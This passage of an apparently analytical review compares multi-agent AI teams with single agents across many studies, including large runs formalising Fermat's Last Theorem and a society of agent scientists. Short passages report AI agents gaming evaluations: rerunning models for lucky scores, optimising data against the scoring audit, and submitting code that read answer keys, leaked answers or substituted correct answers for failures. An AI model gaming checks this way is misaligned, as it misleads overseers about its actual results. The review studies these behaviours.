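The follow-up casts some doubt on how much assigned directions help. On jailbreaks, the researchers compared seven teams that started with no human idea, seven whose five agents all started with the same idea, and seven whose agents each started with a different idea. Different ideas made the search more varied at first (1.9 bits of entropy, against 1.5 for a shared idea), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Neither kind of guidance improved the score, and the teams without guidance finished slightly ahead.

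Seven runs are better evidence than the single run in April, but the tests differed. The August agents received a complete written proposal and were told to implement it first, and specific ideas had also worked less well than vague directions in April. The August agents also ran on a newer model and shared a literature survey, which may have given them enough to start from. Giving each agent a vague direction may still help, but the April result needs repeating.

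Cheating was less common than one might expect after April. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had only rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning, so it may have missed cheating that the agents did not write about.

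Chen and colleagues also tried a production-grade model again, this time letting the agent work on it directly. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is much more encouraging than April's half a point, but the agent had optimised its training data against the audit that produced the score, whereas the main experiments used the same kind of audit only as a final test.

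The follow-up did include a run without communication, on sycophancy. The researchers removed the forum and leaderboard, so five agents searched in parallel without seeing each other's results. After 150 scored methods, the best had closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the normal team. Each condition had only one run, however, and a difference of this size may be chance. A team with a prepared literature survey but no internet access reached 29.4%, about six points above the normal team, and losing the internet is unlikely to make agents that much better. Chen and colleagues also found that repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions, so this test can't show whether the forum helped.

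## What matched comparisons have found

Some matched comparisons show no benefit from letting agents communicate, while others show a large one. Most of the negative results come from questions and short tasks where the agents could not reliably check an answer before submitting it. Most of the positive results come from long searches in which a program scored each attempt. This difference in feedback probably explains much of the disagreement, but none of these studies varied the feedback while keeping the task the same.

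### Evidence that coordination adds little

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of benchmark, model and agent arrangement in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The six benchmarks cover web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office tasks, software engineering and command-line work. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of group: isolated agents whose outputs the system combines, an orchestrated team, a team of peers, and a hybrid. All five arrangements had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

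The results ranged from an 80.8% gain over the single agent, for orchestrated teams on financial analysis, to a 70.0% loss, for isolated agents on game planning. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% to 54% would be an 80% gain. Groups of peers gained 9.2% on web browsing. Every kind of group lost at least 39% on game planning, where each step depends on the one before.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already got more than 45% right. That threshold is a rough average from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, though the model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back to test it.

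Each member of a group had a smaller budget than the single agent because the total was fixed. Kim and colleagues give this as one reason for the losses on planning. The losses are good evidence against dividing a small budget, but they don't show how a team would do if each member had a large enough one. The isolated agents also had no verifier to pick the best answer, so they are a weaker control than best-of-N.

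*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent in a common framework, BenchAgent. Each ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks three times. The single agent got 76.7% right. Only one team, EvoAgent, did better, at 79.7%, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. About two thirds of EvoAgent's lead came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles.

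Fu and colleagues gave every agent the same step limits but did not match tokens, so their ranking supports only limited conclusions. Debate and ChatEval, another discussion-based design, did worse than the single agent despite using 1.4 and 4.3 times as many tokens, which rules out a gain for them on these questions. Three other teams also lost to the single agent, but they used less than half as many tokens and might have done better with an equal budget. EvoAgent beat the single agent but used 27% more tokens, which may explain its lead.

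On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching and reading files, a team design called Jarvis solved 77 tasks and the single agent solved 62. Jarvis, which had lost on the ten benchmarks, also used 28% fewer tokens. EvoAgent did slightly worse than the single agent. Each system ran only once on GAIA, so Jarvis's 15-task lead could be luck.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic) with a single agent given the same total number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team solved two more tasks than the single agent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.80). When the researchers let the team use two to three times as much computing, the team and the single agent each solved 73.9% of the tasks.

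Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also pooled results from nine published studies, many of them tests of debate. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer from one model, the lead disappeared once the control could sample several answers. In the 114 comparisons that matched a named resource, teams scored 1.2 points lower on average. Of these, 96 matched thinking tokens, with an average difference of −0.7 points. Half of the 96 tested a single model that refined its own answer. Without them, the average difference was +0.2 points, so teams did about as well as one agent at equal thinking tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages may not be typical of the field.

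### Evidence that it helps on scored searches

Park and colleagues compared flat teams with the same number of isolated agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games that come without instructions. They ran the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because the games are easy for newer models. Each agent had the same limit on actions in both conditions. Teams of three finished 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three isolated agents, and teams of five finished 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It took 33 isolated agents to match a team of five.

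The teams of five used nearly twice as many output tokens as five isolated agents, but matching them took 33 isolated agents, which used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. The gain was also narrow, since more than four fifths of the team's successes came from two games. Teams trailed until each agent had generated about 400,000 tokens. When five agents shared the number of actions allowed to one, they did worse than a single agent on both games the researchers tried.

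In a second task, agents wrote a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three and 60 isolated agents for three hours each, so both groups had the same total agent-hours. The best team filled an average of 94.5% of the area, and the best isolated agent filled 88.3%. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was too slow. Another agent rebuilt the idea using only the first agent's message and made it fast enough to search every orientation. A third added a bonus for touching the walls. This compares only the best run from each group, so it does not show how a typical team would do.

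Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also had 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four isolated agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461. However, the team's program scored 99.41% after many submissions to the same test of 10,000 images. The standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, so the program could easily miss the threshold on new images. The isolated agents could also resubmit, so this casts more doubt on the team's record than on the comparison between the team and the isolated agents.

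*CORAL* describes a system in which agents share attempts, notes and reusable procedures (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). On a test in which agents speed up a program for a simulated processor, one agent cut the running time to 1,350 clock cycles and four agents cut it to 1,103, but the four made 596 submissions compared with the single agent's 56. A fairer test compared the team with the best of four isolated runs, and the team did better on all three tasks (this one, the packing problem and a scheduling problem). Both sides had four agents, but runs on the first two tasks continued until progress stopped, so the sides did not necessarily use equal tokens or time.

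On the processor task, 17% of attempts that built on another agent's code set a new best score, compared with 9% of all attempts. Qu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents benefited from each other's ideas. But agents may have mostly borrowed code that was already close to the best score, which would make a new best more likely regardless of who had written that code.

*AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of sharing and specialisation separately. Four agents each had an hour to speed up a GPU program. They either worked in isolation, shared their findings, or shared their findings with each agent given a different specialist brief. The researchers tried four programs with each of two models. One of the eight combinations failed in every condition, which left seven to compare.

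Sharing alone helped in five cases and hurt in two, where the final programs ran 13% and 31% slower. It cut the running time by an average of less than 1% across all seven. When the agents also had roles, they produced the fastest program every time and cut the running time by an average of 17.5%. Each condition ran only once, but if the three were equally good, the chance of one of them winning all seven cases would be about one in 700.

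The comparisons did not include isolated agents with the same specialist briefs, so the roles might have produced most of the 17.5% without any sharing. Zhou and colleagues say their comparisons do not isolate individual mechanisms and that they did not measure efficiency at matched compute.

### Teams that stall until they forget

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) matched its conditions by cost, at $20 or $40 a run. One agent spent the whole amount in a single session, four isolated agents divided it, or a team of four divided it and could read each other's scored programs. Three times during the team's run, the harness deleted every agent's session and all earlier attempts except the best program so far, then started four fresh agents from that program.

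These are the averages of three runs, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| Task | One agent | Four isolated agents | Team with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, a programming contest (thousands of points, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Processor program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle solver (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Language-model training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

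The team did best on all four tasks, beating the isolated agents by 1.9% to 15%. The isolated agents closed 63% of the gap between the single agent and the team on the processor program, 55% on the programming contest, 37% on the grid puzzle, and none of it on language-model training.

It would be easy to credit the rest to communication, but only the team had its memory wiped. Tan and colleagues tested the resets separately on the programming contest. They took runs that had stalled and gave each agent 30 more proposals, either in the old session or after a reset:

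| Starting point | Gain from continuing | Gain after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four isolated agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Communication did not prevent the stall. The reset helped in every arrangement and cost little more than half as much as continuing. The team gained the most, but with three repeats and a standard deviation of 6.9 points, the difference between its gain and that of the isolated agents is well within the noise. The team also started from a lower score, and after the reset it averaged about 1,040,000 points, compared with about 1,053,000 for the isolated agents. On this task, isolated agents with regular resets might have matched the team over the whole budget, but no condition tested this.

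According to the logs, long sessions stall because agents attempt less or give up too early. On the contest task, the team's edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first reset, and its reasoning fell to a quarter of its original length. On the processor program, the single agents spent 66% of their money on turns that produced nothing to score. They ended nearly all of those turns by saying that no further progress was possible. One agent said this at 1,710 cycles and later reached 1,644.

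A single long run is a weak control if the agent spends two thirds of its budget on empty turns, even when the team it is compared with has the same budget. If the team does better, part of the gain may come from starting several fresh sessions, which the tester could do without any communication between agents.

### The results side by side

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the possible explanations because it found a benefit on shorter tasks as well. Agents publish short reports to a shared store and cite the earlier reports they build on. A search returns only a few reports and ranks those with more citations higher. In one control, each agent had the same store and search tool but could find only its own reports. This keeps the benefit of taking notes but removes the benefit of reading other agents'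 work.

For four agents running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, reading each other's reports raised the score from 46.8% to 55.1% on web research, from 38.0% to 42.0% on formal proofs, and from 71.6% to 80.0% on software repairs. On finding contradictions planted in software documentation, the score rose from 6.6% to 10.0% (from about 21 contradictions to 32), but this difference could be due to chance. All agents had the same limit on steps but could stop earlier, so their token use may have differed.

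| Study | Task | Group | What was equal | Result for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Six agent benchmarks | Four kinds of group | Total computing budget | From 80.8% better to 70.0% worse than one agent |
| Fu and colleagues | Ten question sets | Six team designs | Step limits for each agent | From 3.1 points ahead of one agent to 8.8 behind |
| *At Equal Inference Cost* | Household tasks | Planner, executor and critic | Model calls | 1.5 points ahead of one agent, not significant |
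| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | 114 published comparisons | Various | A named resource | 1.2 points behind on average |
| Park and colleagues | Unfamiliar games | 5 | Actions for each agent | 8.0% solved, against 2.2% for isolated agents |
| Park and colleagues | Shrinking a digit classifier | 4 | Hours for each agent | 38% smaller than the best isolated result |
| Qu and colleagues | Three programming tasks | 4 | Number of agents | Ahead of the best isolated run on all three |
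| Zhou and colleagues | GPU programs | 4 | Hours for each agent | Under 1% faster than isolated agents with sharing; 17.5% with roles too |
| Tan and colleagues | Four programming and training tasks | 4 | Dollars | 1.9% to 15% ahead of isolated agents, with resets |
| Qi and colleagues | Research, proofs, repairs and an audit | 4 | Step limits for each agent | 3.4 to 8.4 points ahead of agents with private notes |

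### Which explanations fit

The length of the task explains part of the pattern. Park and colleagues' team needed about an hour to catch up with the isolated agents on the digit classifier, and the packing team took the lead after 1.6 hours. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they would have reported that communication does harm. But a long run doesn't guarantee a benefit. On the 12-hour tasks in the Avalon-M1 study, extra agents barely helped, and messaging lowered the final score in 24-hour runs on MLE-bench. Qi and colleagues' teams also gained on ordinary repair and research tasks. A team seems to need enough budget for each agent to find something worth sharing, and how long that takes varies by task.

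Whether a task divides into parts also matters, at least in Kim and colleagues' results. Teams did well on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, and badly on game planning, which doesn't. The packing problem has no obvious parts either, but agents succeeded on it by taking turns to improve one program. A task can therefore suit a team because the agents can divide it or because one agent can continue another's work, and Kim and colleagues' planning task apparently allowed neither.

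Some of the evidence, including the 45% threshold, suggests that teams help less when the single agent is strong. A single agent solved Park and colleagues' game FT09 9% of the time, while a team of three solved it 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues' teams of ten also gained less on most tasks when they used a stronger model. Part of the reason is that an agent that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points. But 45% is not a general limit. Qi and colleagues' agents scored 71.6% on software repairs when they kept their notes private, and 8.4 points more when they could read each other's. In Fu and colleagues' tests, debate raised the score on a set of coding problems from 85.0% to 94.7%.

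The model's strength and the task's remaining room for improvement are also separate factors. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models in most of the sceptical studies, yet a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents still gained a lot on the digit classifier, which had plenty of room for improvement. A tester should therefore expect the gain from coordination to shrink as a particular task nears its limit, but should not assume that better models make teams useless.

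Feedback from a verifier fits the results best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of what happens without it. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the share changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

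Discussion therefore lowers accuracy whenever p is above a / (a + b). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, this threshold is about 67%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55%, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that discussion helps weak agents and harms strong ones on whole tasks. A reliable verifier would reject nearly all changes from right to wrong, which would bring b close to zero and the threshold close to 100%.

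Logs from two studies show agents abandoning right answers. Fu and colleagues examined 371 school maths problems that ChatEval's agents discussed. On 36 problems, the first agent's answer was right but the final answer was wrong. The reverse happened on only six. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small model all agreed on a wrong answer after debating 16.4% of questions, compared with only 2.4% for five answers given separately.

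Park and colleagues model the opposite case, in which a verifier confirms each step. Suppose a task needs several improvements in a row, and agents take different times to find each one:

time for isolated agents = the smallest, over agents, of (the sum of that agent's times for all steps)

time for a team = the sum, over steps, of (the shortest time any agent takes for that step)

If one agent needs 1, 6 and 2 hours for three steps and another needs 5, 2 and 4, the faster agent working alone finishes in 9 hours. If the two share each improvement as soon as one finds it, they finish in 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours. With only one step, communication saves no time. The advantage also shrinks if agents copy each other, because four agents with the same idea search no faster than one. The model assumes that agents can share an improvement without taking any time or effort, which is optimistic for anything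 more complicated than a file.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the official tests run only after the agents have finished. Teams of two solved 60.7% of tasks, and pairs of isolated agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either agent succeeded. The model predicts this result, but Park and colleagues ran only two team trials and treat the result as descriptive. Each team also had to submit one shared result, while each isolated pair effectively got two chances.

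The MLE-bench result also fits this pattern, because the agents' validation scores were probably not comparable, and a score is useful to a team only if it means the same thing for every member.

Qi and colleagues' gain on web research is the main counterexample, because no program scored the answers while the agents searched. Citations may have partly substituted for a verifier. When the researchers ranked reports by relevance alone, accuracy with eight agents fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. Reports that named the right source documents also received about twice as many citations as reports that named other documents. A score is probably the best guide to which results deserve further work, but a weaker signal may be enough.

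Team size does little to explain why the studies disagree, because most teams with a clear gain had only three to five agents, and so did some of those without one. Size matters more in larger groups, where its effect depends on how much each agent has to read. Qi and colleagues tested groups of up to 128 agents. When the task was to find contradictions, the score rose with every doubling and reached 50.9%, while debating agents, which read everything the others wrote, never got above 7%. On formal proofs, most of the improvement came with the first 16 agents. AutoScientists and Wang and colleagues' forum teams also did worse at their largest sizes. Limiting how much each agent reads may therefore help, but not if the task has too little work for the extra agents.

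### How to settle the question

A sceptic could argue that each positive study leaves another explanation open. Tan and colleagues gave their team resets that the isolated agents lacked, and Zhou and colleagues gave their best team roles that their isolated agents lacked. Park and colleagues reported the best packing run on each side, and Qu and colleagues did not fix the budget on their hardest tasks. Where researchers have matched resources more carefully, the average gain is close to zero. In the Avalon-M1 study, letting one agent think for longer recovered about nine tenths of the team's gain. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), a study of agents that search for scientific laws, leaves open whether exchanging partial results adds anything, because its communication schemes also differed in timing and in how they handled past attempts.

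The best evidence for teams comes from a single game, LP85. Isolated agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it in 13 of 20. An isolated agent's true success rate is therefore very unlikely to be above 4.6%. Even at that rate, at least one of five isolated agents would succeed only 21% of the time, so extra attempts can't explain the teams' 65%. One agent given five times the usual number of actions didn't finish the game either. Supporters can also point out that most of the sceptical studies gave agents the same question and no way to check the answer, so the agents had little to tell each other and no means of judging what they were told.

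I would be wrong to treat these as equally good accounts of scored research tasks.

 On tasks with a verifier, LP85 shows that a coordination gain can be real, while the sceptical results leave its usual size in doubt.

An experiment could separate the two readings by varying three things on one task:

1. Communication: four agents either read each other's programs or work in isolation.
2. Resets: the harness either wipes the agents' memory after each quarter of the budget or never does. An isolated agent must restart from its own best program, because restarting from the group's best would be a form of communication.
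3. Feedback: agents see a score after every proposal, or only at the end of each quarter.

This gives eight conditions, which should all have the same token budget and list of starting directions so that neither resets nor roles can favour one side. If the sceptics are right, the team's lead should mostly disappear once the isolated agents have resets too. If teams work because of verified progress, the lead should survive the resets and shrink when scores become rare.

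The second prediction concerns a difference between two differences, which takes about twice as many runs per condition to detect as a simple gap between two arms:

n ≈ 32 × (σ / δ)²

Scores in Tan and colleagues' programming contest had a standard deviation of about 54,000 points in the two arms with four agents. A tester would need about ten runs of each condition to detect a change of 100,000 points in the team's lead. At $20 a run, all 80 runs would cost about $1,600. One cheap task would not show whether the result holds for research in general, so the tester should repeat the experiment on a different kind of task, such as training a language model.

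## Runs with hundreds or thousands of agents

The largest group in the matched comparisons had 128 agents. Developers have also run groups of about 1,000, which have produced a computer-checked proof of a famous theorem, a previously unknown enzyme system and hundreds of research papers. These results are real, but on their own they don't show that 1,000 agents were needed. To judge that, a reader needs to know what the developer scored, what did the scoring, and how a smaller group or a group of unconnected agents did on the same problem.

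More agents don't necessarily produce better results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one team of 100 agents scored below ten teams of ten. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 with up to five subagents cost 2.2 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, with no significant gain in score.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and leaves many steps to the expert reader. Formalising it requires writing out every step for a proof assistant such as Lean.

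Dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician behind the human effort to formalise the theorem, reports that they followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument. The agents therefore had to fill in a known proof in far greater detail, not discover a new one. That work divides into thousands of pieces, which suits a large team.

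The agents' early attempts still failed because the agents lost track of the project as it grew. The researchers then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements to prove. Any agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and the others could query the graph for pieces that were ready to work on. Each statement was kept with its proof in a separate file, so many agents could work without editing the same code. Excluding boilerplate, only about 7% of the finished proof's code came from the failed attempts, according to the Chinese news report *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* from 华尔街见闻.

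The agents were stuck before the change and finished after it, which is some evidence that organisation mattered. But the later agents also inherited code from the earlier ones, and a researcher was directing the work, so the platform may not explain all of the improvement.

In a second run, in November, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without the platform and with no researcher steering them (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One lead agent assigned work to the other 999. The agents started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas (auxiliary theorems) from the September proof. They shared code through Git and used an ordinary database to claim tasks and leave notes.

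| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | A lead agent, Git and a database |
| Elapsed time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

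The larger team finished about nine times as fast, but nearly everything else had changed too. It used a newer model and was given ready-made milestones, and the 47 lemmas saved an unknown amount of work. The September proof had also been public for two months. The agents could not download it because their sandboxes had no internet access, but a tester would want to know whether the model had been trained on any of it.

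Which run used more also depends on whether the budget is measured in agent-hours or tokens. The team of 1,000 used 28,700 agent-hours. The September team would have needed 109 agents working for the full 11 days to match that, so it probably used fewer. But the team of 1,000 generated only a third as many tokens as the September team, or about two million per agent. Generating two million tokens takes 11 hours at 50 tokens a second, the speed Zarov and colleagues assumed for Avalon-M1. The agents presumably spent much of the remaining time running Lean or waiting for work.

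Lines of code would be a worse measure than either. The November team was faster, but it generated about 1,080 tokens for each line of its proof, compared with about 460 for the September team. Measured by lines per token, the November team was less than half as productive.

### What a checked proof establishes

A proof checker is close to an ideal verifier for a group this large, because Lean won't accept a false step by chance, however many attempts the agents make. 华尔街见闻 reports that the September proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the crudest trick of adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.

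Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only exponents divisible by four would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Anthropic therefore ran a program to compare the agents' statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the two matched. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication differs from the theorem in the preprint. A correct proof can also be unreadable. In the GRH Polymath project, which Torres also describes, mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from a formally verified proof that nobody yet understands.

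A finished proof is also poor evidence about team size, because the final result is only a yes or a no, and a team of 100 might have got the same yes. Extra agents save time only while there is separate work for them to do:

time ≥ the larger of (total work / number of agents) and (the longest chain of dependent steps)

Suppose a proof takes 2,000 agent-hours, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 20 hours. Ten agents then need at least 200 hours, and 100 agents need at least 20. A thousand agents also need at least 20 hours, so the extra 900 may save no time. Running the Fermat proof with groups of several sizes would show at what size adding agents stops saving time.

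The usual controls are impractical for runs this large. At 50 tokens a second, one agent would take about 15 months to generate two billion tokens. A thousand isolated agents with two million tokens each would each have to write the whole proof alone. They would almost certainly all fail, so comparing a run with them wouldn't measure the effect of coordination. A team of 100 agents is a more practical control because it could generate two billion tokens in under five days.

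The tester can compare the teams' progress as well as their final success by recording how many of the 60 milestones each team has proved after every hour and every 100 million tokens. The milestones also allow a partly isolated arm, in which 60 groups of 16 or 17 agents could each try to prove one milestone, assuming the milestones it depends on and seeing none of the other groups' work. If these groups got as far as the connected team, most of the coordination would have come from the list of milestones, which the researchers supplied.

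In a comparison of group sizes, the availability of computing resources and the use of reminders would have to be the same at every size. Martin reports that more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so a comparison on such a machine would partly reflect the machine's capacity. The lead agent also received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. Tan and colleagues' agents often gave up too early, so a smaller team might do worse simply because it had no reminders.

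One very large proof also doesn't show that big teams speed up research in general. Later in September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development. Those measures cover a whole company's work and predate Fable 5.2, so they don't test the November team, but they are closer than a proof to what forecasters want to know.

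### New constructions and laboratory leads

Some discoveries are almost as easy to check as a proof. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents from different model families pursue a shared goal without a coordinator and build up their own scientific literature. Across 12 construction problems and two further case studies, the agents obtained new results on five problems. For one of these, they found new exact kissing configurations in 11 dimensions, each an arrangement of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. A program can check a configuration by confirming that each sphere touches the central one and that none of the 182,106 pairs overlap.

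Comparing the results with earlier literature establishes that they are new, but it doesn't measure what the agents gained from one another, because the earlier researchers had different tools and budgets. Agents working alone, drawn from the same mix of models, would be a fairer control.

In biology, a promising result may still need months of laboratory work. Torres (2026), in *No. 027* of the same newsletter, reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a sequence database for 21 hours and identified an uncharacterised enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the biochemical work, and by September they had not yet determined what the system does. Measuring what the agents added would also require knowing how many of their leads failed and what a smaller search of the same database would have found.

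A tester could have two groups submit equally many leads and send them all to a laboratory that doesn't know which group proposed which. If 10% of one group's leads hold up and 30% of the other's, the average rate is 20%, and the rule of thumb for sample size gives

n ≈ 16 × (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.2² = 64 leads from each group

Even 128 laboratory tests would compare only one run of each group. Torres mentions a set of 12 biology problems that would suit such a test, because a standard laboratory can check each answer within days or weeks.

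### A Society of AI Scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, released on November 19, 2026, studied a community of agents working on many questions at once, rather than towards one kind of result as in a proof or a search. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the experiment, and Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, the experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. The human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers.

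The 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, shared a preprint server. They wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models of at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check results by running code. Ahmad and colleagues measured several aspects of this work separately because no single score covers all of it.

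One question was whether the numbers in the papers were real. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. Single agents did far worse in *Into the Unknown*, where most of their papers failed an integrity check, though that check covered much more than recomputation.

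Every point on a graph can match the file it came from even when the experiment was broken. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

The agents were fairly candid about failure. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% wrongly treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. If a method raises measured accuracy by two points with a standard error of five, the result is not significant, but the true gain could still be ten.

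### Reviewers who read and reviewers who ran the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65. The referees judged papers by the text alone. Given 16 drafts with a known flaw, they caught it in 11. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An editor could therefore learn almost nothing from the objection about whether a paper still had the flaw.

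When an outage stopped the referees, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the accuracy reported in that paper fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

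Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the editor might also have objected to sound code. A better comparison would give the same 16 pairs of drafts to reviewers who read the code. The evidence on whether the referees' complaints were right is firmer. A guest editor turned 276 of the complaints into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the headline conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%), so the referees had some ability to tell which problems were serious.

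Ahmad and colleagues' 21 text-only judging set-ups also failed a sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. Adding reviewers would not necessarily fix this, because agents running on the same models share blind spots. MoltJournal, an agent-run preprint server described by Torres, draws its review panels from different model families where possible. This should help with errors specific to one family, but reviewers still need access to the code.

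### Agent studies against human papers

Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 agent studies with 202 human preprints from the same months, removed the authors' names, and had two Gemini models rate the full texts on a ten-point scale. The agents' papers scored 2.08 points higher on how well claims fitted the evidence, 2.01 higher on experimental rigour and 1.27 higher on reproducibility. The human papers scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance.

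Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's, but their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. If the result is right, it is better evidence that the procedure helps than that a large community does.

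The ratings are also doubtful. The Gemini models read only text, and text-only judges proved unreliable in the same experiment. The agents also won on matching claims to evidence, which is odd because their own journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Experts who had worked on the same questions, as in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, would be better judges, but rating 202 pairs would take them far too long.

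A comparison within one subject avoids some of these problems. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, in which a model must learn new material without losing what it learned before. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and offered no solution.

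This is a large difference, but the conferences had already rejected many weaker human papers, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies in the same way. Suppose the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions. The fair comparison would then be with the best quarter of the agents' studies, about 31 of them. The last column gives the highest percentages that such a selection could reach, if it happened to pick every study that met the criterion:

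| | Human papers | All agent studies | Best possible quarter of agent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces something new | 90% | 20% | 81% |
| Proposes a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% | 45% |

Selection could therefore explain most of the difference in new concepts, but only if referees chose almost perfectly for novelty, and it can't explain the difference in working solutions. The agents were probably worse at inventing methods, but by less than the gap between 20% and 90% suggests.

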